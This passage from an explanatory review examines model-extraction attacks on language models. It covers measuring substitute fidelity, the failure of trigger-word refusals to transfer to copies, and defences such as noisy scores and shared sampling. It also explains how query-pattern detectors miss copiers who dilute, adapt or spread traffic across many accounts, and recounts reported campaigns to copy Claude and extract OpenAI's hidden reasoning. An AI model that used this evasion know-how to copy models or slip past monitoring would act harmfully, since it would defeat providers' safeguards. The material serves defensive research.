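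If so, 1,000 queries made none of the six substitutes much more capable or more like the target, and made some of them worse. The paper gives no scores for the untrained substitute or the target on these tests, so readers can't confirm this or calculate how much of the gap between the two each method closed. The comparison shows that methods can rank differently on accuracy and fidelity, but it is poor evidence of how much of the target any of them copied.

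The ranking may not hold for other models either. In their experiments on defences, Liu and colleagues used a 72-billion-parameter Qwen target and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen substitute that had no instruction training. When no defence was applied to the target's answers, QEDKS reached 63.34% accuracy and SeqKD 57.62%, the reverse of their order with the Llama models.

### Overlap and contamination

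A substitute can score well on a benchmark because its training data contained the test questions, or questions very like them. Liu and colleagues removed queries that exactly matched a test question after standardising case and spacing, but this leaves reworded versions. Their pool also includes training questions from every one of the six benchmarks except TruthfulQA. These questions make up 8.75% of the pool, or about 88 of 1,000 queries.

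Contamination can also come from the target, since a target that has learned the answers to a benchmark may pass on some of that advantage through its replies to unrelated prompts. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on benchmark questions, then had it answer general instructions or write sequences of numbers. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model on these outputs and, as a control, did the same with a target that had no benchmark training. The table shows the smaller model's accuracy in percent.

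| Benchmark | Training text | Before training | Ordinary target | Benchmark-trained target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Answers to instructions | 26.26 | 26.26 | 31.31 |
| GPQA | Number sequences | 26.26 | 28.28 | 29.80 |
| ARC-Challenge | Answers to instructions | 50.00 | 49.23 | 57.25 |
| ARC-Challenge | Number sequences | 50.00 | 47.44 | 56.31 |

The evidence is stronger for ARC-Challenge than for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The GPQA test has only 198 questions, so the gain from 26.26% to 31.31% is ten extra correct answers. But for ARC-Challenge, the target had trained on separate practice questions, not on the test, so that result shows that general skill at a test can pass through unrelated text. Only the weaker GPQA result concerns leaked test questions. The two models also came from the same family, which may make this kind of transfer easier.

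*Data Laundering* (2024) warns that researchers can cause such contamination by accident when they don't know what a target trained on. Checking the queries for overlap would not detect it. The paper suggests a benchmark with private answers, which helps if the target has never seen them. Another option is to use questions written after the target's training ended.

### Refusals and behaviour outside the tests

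Liu and colleagues took their 3,000 fidelity prompts from the same pool as the queries, so their BERTScores are weak evidence of fidelity in other languages, long conversations or specialised subjects. Measuring fidelity in those areas requires prompts from a different source.

Standard scores can miss changes in behaviour even on familiar prompts. Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, argue that a substitute can match its target on perplexity or task accuracy and still differ in truthfulness and ethical judgement, partly because its training text contains few relevant examples. They retrained several small substitutes, with 120 million to 1.2 billion parameters, to prefer better answers. Their measure of ethical judgement improved by 5% to 9%, while perplexity rose by at most 1.6%. A property that can change this much while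 perplexity barely changes should be tested separately. The size of the effect may differ in larger models.

Refusals are easy to overlook because they are rare in most test sets. If the target refuses 2% of the test prompts, a substitute that never refuses can still agree with it on the other 98%. A researcher should therefore also report how often the substitute refuses when the target does, and how often it refuses when the target answers.

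Refusals may carry over poorly to a substitute. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) argues that a substitute trained only on answers, never refusals, has nothing from which to learn the target's safeguards. Mansurov and colleagues tested an artificial version of this by training targets to refuse any prompt that contained certain trigger words, which the targets did at least 99% of the time. Substitutes trained on the targets' written answers to ordinary instructions refused 0% to 3% of prompts with the trigger, while those trained on the targets' token probabilities for the same instructions refused 19% to 85.5%.

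A hidden trigger is much narrower than a real safeguard, which responds to the meaning of a request, so real refusals might transfer to a substitute model better than a trigger does. The substitute may also have safeguards from earlier training. Testing it before and after extraction would show which safeguards it already had and which it learned or lost.

### How studies of defences define success

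A defence against extraction succeeds if it makes the substitute worse without spoiling the service for customers. Jiang measures the two sides in DistillGuard with a pair of ratios:

Distillation effectiveness = substitute's score with the defence / substitute's score without it

Distillation cost = 1 − (target's score with the defence / target's score without it)

A good defence has low values for both effectiveness and cost. Effectiveness near 1 means the substitute did as well as it would have without the defence, and a cost near 0 means customers lose little. The table gives effectiveness for three tests, then the average effectiveness and cost.

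| Defence | Mathematics | Programming | Conversation | Average effectiveness | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free rewording | 1.024 | 0.986 | 1.026 | 1.012 | 0.070 |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 0.982 | 1.026 | 0.930 | 0.980 | 0.098 |
| Final answer only | 0.463 | 1.026 | 0.944 | 0.811 | 0.311 |
| Limit of 512 tokens | 0.950 | 1.020 | 0.988 | 0.986 | 0.046 |
| Limit of 1,024 tokens | 0.994 | 0.973 | 0.989 | 0.985 | 0.014 |

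Jiang's conclusion that most of the defences barely work is based on effectiveness, which divides the substitute's score by that of an undefended copy and doesn't account for the substitute's score before training. Suppose a substitute scores 60% before training and 68% after an undefended extraction. A defence that prevented all learning would leave it at 60%. The share of the gap recovered would be zero, but effectiveness would be 60 / 68, or 0.88, which looks like a weak defence. Jiang's substitute was already a capable model and the results table doesn't include its untrained scores, so values near 1 could mean that the defences failed or that there was little to learn.

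The one large effect is also hard to interpret. Returning only final answers reduced the target's own mathematics score from 78.4% to 12.6%, even though the defence removes the working after the target has solved the problem and should leave correct answers correct. The removal step probably damaged or lost many of the answers. If the same happened to the training data, the substitute's low score is due to bad answers as well as missing reasoning.

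Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that judged the conversations, was also the substitute's starting model. Jiang acknowledges a possible bias but argues that it applies equally to every experiment. This is doubtful for the rewording defence, because the same model did the rewording. The substitute trained on the judge's phrasing may have gained an advantage, and it got the highest conversation score, 8.41 out of 10, compared with 8.20 without a defence.

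## Query limits, detection and reported campaigns

A provider can make copying harder by raising the price, limiting how many queries each account can send, returning less detail, or monitoring traffic for signs of extraction. All four measures can also inconvenience ordinary customers, so a provider has to decide how much to inconvenience them to stop a few copiers.

### Prices and account limits

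Price is a weak barrier to a well-funded company. If a service charges $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, 16 million exchanges with 100-token prompts and 4,000-token answers cost about $322,000. *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 30.84 million GPU hours for training the open-weight model Llama 3 405B, or about $62 million at an assumed $2 per hour. A tenfold price increase would bring the queries to $3.2 million, about a twentieth of the estimated training cost, and every other customer would also pay ten times as much.

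Per-account query limits do little to stop a copier who has many accounts. If a service allows T queries per account and the copier controls K accounts, the copier's query budget is KT. Anthropic reported that three campaigns against its model Claude involved over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. Many paying customers probably use a language model more than that.

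A provider can respond by making accounts harder to open or by making extra accounts less useful. In *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) propose a way to make extra accounts less useful. A language model uses random numbers to sample its tokens. Under their method, the provider derives these numbers from the subject of the prompt and the number of similar prompts the account has already sent. Two accounts that each send their third prompt on a subject therefore get the same random numbers, and if the prompts are identical, they get the same answer. A customer with one account notices no difference, because that account's answers still vary as before.

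The effect is easiest to calculate for a model that takes no prompt, such as an image generator that produces random faces. Normally, the error that comes from having limited training data shrinks roughly as

1/√(KT)

With shared random numbers, all K accounts receive the same T images, and the error shrinks only as

1/√T

With 100 accounts and 1,000 queries per account, the error is ten times as large with the defence as without it, and no smaller than it would be with a single account.

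With prompts, the loss depends on how many different questions the task allows. Diao and colleagues found that the defence made substitutes worse at school and competition mathematics and at programming. The defence should help less against a copier who wants a broad range of abilities and rarely asks similar questions. It has no effect on a model that always picks the most probable token, because such a model uses no random numbers.

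### Adding noise to the scores

*Caliber* is for services that return scores. When the provider suspects an account of extraction, it adds random noise to the logits instead of closing the account. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If there are two classes and their logits differ by g, the top answer stays the same with probability

Φ(g / (√2 σ))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. For a gap of 2, noise with σ = 1 leaves the answer unchanged 92% of the time, and noise with σ = 2 does so 76% of the time.

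The same noise can ruin one model and barely affect another, because some models produce logits that are much further apart. Wang and colleagues therefore measure the noise relative to S, the model's median gap between its two highest logits:

v = σ² / S²

On this scale, accuracy fell along a similar curve for very different models, including image classifiers and language models answering multiple-choice questions. A provider can use the curve to find how much noise will lower accuracy to a chosen level. When the researchers fitted a separate curve to each model, the resulting accuracy missed the target by 0.6% to 1.4% on average.

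If the provider adds random noise to its scores, a copier can reduce it by repeating each query and averaging the results. Reducing the noise variance from v to a usable level u takes at least v/u queries per input, however the copier combines the answers. If v is 1 and the copier needs 0.1, a budget of 10,000 queries yields usable scores for at most 1,000 inputs. The provider can also derive the noise from the input, so that an exact repeat returns the same scores and averaging doesn't reduce the noise.

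This bound applies to one input at a time. A substitute trains on thousands of inputs, and noise in the scores for similar inputs partly cancels out during training, even if the copier never repeats a query. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and call the minimum number of queries for a whole extraction an open problem. In their experiments, the substitutes' performance generally declined along with the quality of the scores.

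They argue that a provider can reasonably flag more accounts if customers flagged by mistake only get lower-quality answers. But the noisy answers are meant to look plausible, so these customers might rely on wrong predictions without knowing it. If their accounts were closed instead, they would at least know that something had happened.

### Detection from query patterns

Juuti and colleagues published PRADA, an early detector, in 2019. For each new query, it measures the distance to the nearest earlier query, then tests whether these distances follow a bell curve, on the assumption that an ordinary customer's would. Many extraction methods produce a different pattern. The Jacobian-based augmentation by Papernot's group, for example, changes every input value by the same amount λ, so each new image of d pixels lies λ√d from the image it came from. With λ = 0.1 and 784 pixels, that distance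 is always 2.8, unless some pixels reach the end of their range.

SEAT (Zhang, Chen and Wagner, 2021) searches an account's queries for unusually similar pairs. An account that sends many slightly altered copies of the same images produces far more such pairs than one that sends holiday photographs.

Both detectors were less useful on text. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, ran them on prompts, following the original procedures as closely as possible. PRADA raised alarms on 51.6% of ordinary users and 49.0% of copiers. For SEAT, the rates were 14.3% and 15.0%, so an alarm from either detector gave almost no information about whether the user was copying the model.

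Their own detector looks at a large batch of queries, called a window, instead of individual ones. The window can contain traffic from one account or many. The detector turns each query into an embedding and compares the window with past traffic that the provider believes to be ordinary. The comparison uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which depends on a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones:

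MMD² = average similarity within the window + average similarity within past traffic − 2 × average similarity between the two

Suppose past queries have an average similarity of 0.30 to one another. A new window of ordinary traffic should have about the same similarity both within itself and to past traffic, which gives 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.30 = 0. A window of extraction queries about one medical subject might have a similarity of 0.50 within itself and 0.25 to past traffic, which gives 0.30 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.30.

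The provider repeatedly compares ordinary batches with one another and sets the threshold at the value that 95% of the results fall below. This requires no examples of extraction, so the provider doesn't have to know what method a copier will use.

The signal weakens quickly when extraction queries are mixed with ordinary ones. If a share ρ of the queries in a window comes from a copier, the expected value of MMD² is ρ² times its value for a window of extraction queries alone. In the example, it falls from 0.30 to 0.003 when the copier's share is 10%, and to 0.00075 when it is 5%. Larger windows help because they reduce random variation. In tests on five of their data sets, Liu, Guo and Dong detected 4.8% of windows with 10% extraction queries when each window held 100 queries, and 93.6% when it held 1,500.

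The next table gives their main results, in percent, for windows of 1,500 queries. It uses versions of PRADA and SEAT that they adapted to text. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far each query lies from the average of ordinary traffic, allowing for how much that traffic varies in each direction.

| Detector | False alarms | Detected, 5% extraction queries | Detected, 10% | Detected, 25% | Detected, 100% |
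|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3 | 59.0 | 93.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2 | 70.5 | 83.2 | 91.9 | 100.0 |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6 | 31.7 | 64.5 | 93.2 | 100.0 |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3 | 18.9 | 25.4 | 58.2 | 77.8 |

The false-alarm rate matters a great deal because extraction is rare. Suppose a provider checks a million windows, and 10% of the queries in 1,000 of them are for extraction. MMD would catch 937 of these windows and raise about 3,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in four would be real. The Mahalanobis detector would catch 832 and raise about 142,000 false alarms, too many to investigate.

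These tests were probably easier than the task a large provider faces. In many of them, the ordinary traffic came from a single narrow source, such as film reviews, and the copier sent sentences from Wikipedia, so the system may have detected the change of subject. A general-purpose service receives film reviews, encyclopedia text, code and homework, so a change of subject would stand out less.

The provider also needs past traffic free of extraction queries to calibrate its detector, and it may not have this if someone has been copying the model unnoticed for months. When Liu, Guo and Dong contaminated 1% of the reference traffic with extraction queries, the false-alarm rate stayed at 1.1%, but detection of windows with 5% extraction queries fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. With 5% of the reference traffic contaminated, the detector flagged 62.7% of ordinary windows.

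The researchers also tested a copier who adapts by choosing queries that look more like ordinary traffic. This lowered detection from 84% to between 70% and 78% when extraction queries made up 5% of the window, but made no difference at 10% or more. Adapting also reduced the substitute's agreement with the target from 78.3% to about 70%. The test covered one task and two simple ways of adapting, and the researchers expect that stronger methods exist.

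### Generated queries and natural ones

In their October 2026 benchmark, Liu and colleagues compared extraction traffic from QEDKS, which builds its questions from templates and the target's earlier answers, with traffic from a fixed pool, 80% of which was prompts that people had sent to chatbots. The table shows how many batches of 50 queries each detector flagged.

| Detector | QEDKS queries | Pool queries | Ordinary queries |
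|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 4 |
| SEAT | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 4 |
| PRADA | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 1 of 4 |

MMD and SEAT flagged all of the generated traffic and almost none of the traffic from the pool. The difference is too large to be chance, but the false-alarm rates are based on only four ordinary batches, which makes them almost meaningless. A detector that wrongly flagged half of all ordinary batches would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none of the four.

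This result seems to conflict with the other study, in which MMD detected copiers who used natural sentences from Wikipedia. The two are consistent if detection depends on how closely the queries resemble the provider's usual traffic, not on whether a person wrote them. Wikipedia sentences are unusual for a service that classifies film reviews, while prompts from chatbot users are normal for a chatbot.

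The benchmark suggests that copiers face a trade-off between learning efficiently and avoiding detection. Li and colleagues found that a substitute learned more per query from QEDKS questions than from ordinary ones, but QEDKS questions are also easier to recognise. Providers that monitor the text of queries will therefore mostly catch copiers who use distinctive prompts. Nobody seems to have tested the case in between, where a copier uses active learning to choose from a pool of real user prompts. Each prompt would look normal, but the selection might still be unusual as a whole.

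There is also a theoretical limit on any detector that sees only queries. Write D for the total variation distance between windows of extraction traffic and windows of ordinary traffic. Then

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ D

If the copier's queries come from the same source as the customers' queries, D is zero, and the detector must flag the copier and the customers equally often. Even when D is large, finding the difference may take too much computing. Karchmer proved a result of this kind in 2023 for targets that a moderately sized decision tree can represent. If noisy parities are as hard to learn as cryptographers believe, no efficient test of the queries can both let ordinary customers through and stop every efficient copier. The proof doesn't show that copying a large language model undetected is practical, and it doesn't apply to other evidence that providers rely on heavily,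 such as payment details and the timing of requests.

### The campaigns companies have reported

Almost all public information about large-scale extraction comes from the companies that say someone copied their models. Anthropic published the most detailed account in February 2026, attributing the 16 million exchanges to three Chinese companies.

| Company | Exchanges | Share of total | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
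|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 0.9% | Reasoning, grading answers against a rubric, rewording politically sensitive answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 20.5% | Reasoning, use of software tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 78.5% | Coding, use of software tools |

DeepSeek is the best known of the three but accounts for less than 1% of the total. The campaigns concentrated on a few abilities instead of sampling everything Claude can do, which fits the research finding that narrow imitation works better than broad imitation. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, similarly says that a developer can target specific skills by choosing which prompts to send and how many.

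Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, information attached to requests, and in some cases reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. It describes this evidence without publishing it. It also says it caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

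Repetitive prompts exposed the campaigns. One prompt that Anthropic published, a request for careful data analysis, would look harmless on its own, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. This resembles the traffic that MMD and SEAT detected in the benchmark. A copier who used varied, natural prompts would be harder to notice, so the reported campaigns may not represent how copiers in general choose their queries.

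That month, OpenAI made similar accusations in a memo to US lawmakers, saying that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on its models and those of other developers (The Deep View, *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*, 2026). In April, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote of coordinated campaigns using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" (ASIS International). In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) summarised the claims by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic more cautiously. She described the conduct as a breach of the companies' terms of service and noted that Anthropic itself had judged which interactions were distillation attempts.

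The companies also present copying as a safety problem. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that a copier can reproduce a model's core capabilities without its safety measures. Experiments on small models give this some support, but they don't show how often it happens in models as large as those Chinese companies release.

### Attempts to obtain hidden reasoning

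Later reports focus on models' reasoning. Many models work through a problem in text that the provider hides, showing the user only a summary and the final answer. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an attempt to obtain this hidden text. The campaign's operators manipulated exchanges with the models, but did not break OpenAI's encryption or gain access to stored conversations.

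The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* gives OpenAI's account of the activity, which began at a low volume on 1 July. OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and later linked more than 15,000 users to the same kind of prompt. It says it had fully stopped the activity by 28 July.

OpenAI attributed a core group of these users to people associated with Moonshot AI but said it was unclear whether a single actor was behind all the activity. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence for the link. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI called the attempts "not necessarily successful" and gave no success rate, so we can't tell from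 the 16,000 requests how much reasoning, if any, anyone obtained. Outside researchers had reported related flaws and OpenAI confirmed them, so the weakness was real.

Tom's Hardware also describes a September report in which Anthropic accused Moonshot of relaying almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day. OpenAI's July figures average about four requests per user over two days. No reasonable per-account limit would have stopped either campaign. If the relayed requests came from Moonshot's own customers, they would also have looked much like ordinary traffic, so checking prompts alone would have revealed little.

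Moonshot has rejected part of the accusation, denying in July that its model Kimi K3 came from distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models.

### What hidden reasoning adds

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, reported an experiment on how much a copier gains from hidden reasoning. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), OpenAI trained two versions of the same student model on a teacher's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One version was trained on the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other on what a normal user would see, including summaries of the reasoning.

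After fine-tuning on this material, the student that had seen the exact reasoning usually did better than the one that had seen only summaries. OpenAI then trained both further by reinforcement learning. The first student was then ahead only when both could use the largest amount of computing tested to produce their answers, and the second did better with less.

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* says that the advantage persisted at higher computing budgets after the further training, but doesn't mention that it reversed at lower ones. OpenAI concludes that protecting exact reasoning can limit how much cyberattack capability a copier acquires. The evidence supports this for a copier who has a large computing budget or who stops after imitation. For others, hiding the reasoning may make little difference.

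Comparing the two students measures how much the exact reasoning adds to the visible output, but not how much a student learns from the visible output alone. When an answer includes its working, the visible output can be most of what a copier needs, as it was for the small mathematics model that Nie and colleagues copied.

OpenAI also reported that its hidden reasoning has become harder to extract. In its own automated tests, attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. OKDIARIO says the tests used six attacking models that adapted to the system's responses. The tests cover only attacks that OpenAI could generate itself, and a determined outsider might find others. The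 company says it still takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week.

### What exchange counts can and can't show

The number of exchanges measures how much traffic a provider attributes to a copier, not how much the copier's model improved. Using many more answers brought little improvement in *s1* and in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, so sixteen million exchanges could have improved the copier's model greatly or only slightly.

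The amount of training data in an exchange also varies. A model working on a coding task with software tools can take dozens of exchanges to complete it. If the average were 50, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would amount to 260,000 tasks. DeepSeek used some of its exchanges to have Claude grade answers, which provides a training signal but no text to imitate. Some of the traffic may have been used for testing, or produced answers that the copier later threw away.

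According to a Just Security analysis that treats the reported campaigns as a security threat, outsiders cannot easily measure how much capability any of them produced. The benefit probably varies with the ability targeted and the design of the model, according to the same analysis.

Interconnects' *The distillation panic* questions whether the practice is unusual. Its author works on the Olmo models at the research institute Ai2 and says they learned partly from closed models. He calls distillation through commercial APIs a long-standing grey area and notes that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open-weight ones. When a lawyer for OpenAI asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk began his answer by saying that AI companies generally distil. None of this excuses fraudulent accounts, but it makes it harder to attribute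 a Chinese model's abilities to one American source, because the developer may have drawn on several models and its own research.

To measure what the exchanges contributed, someone would have to train the same model with and without them and compare the scores. Only the accused companies have the models and data to do this, and they have little reason to publish the result.
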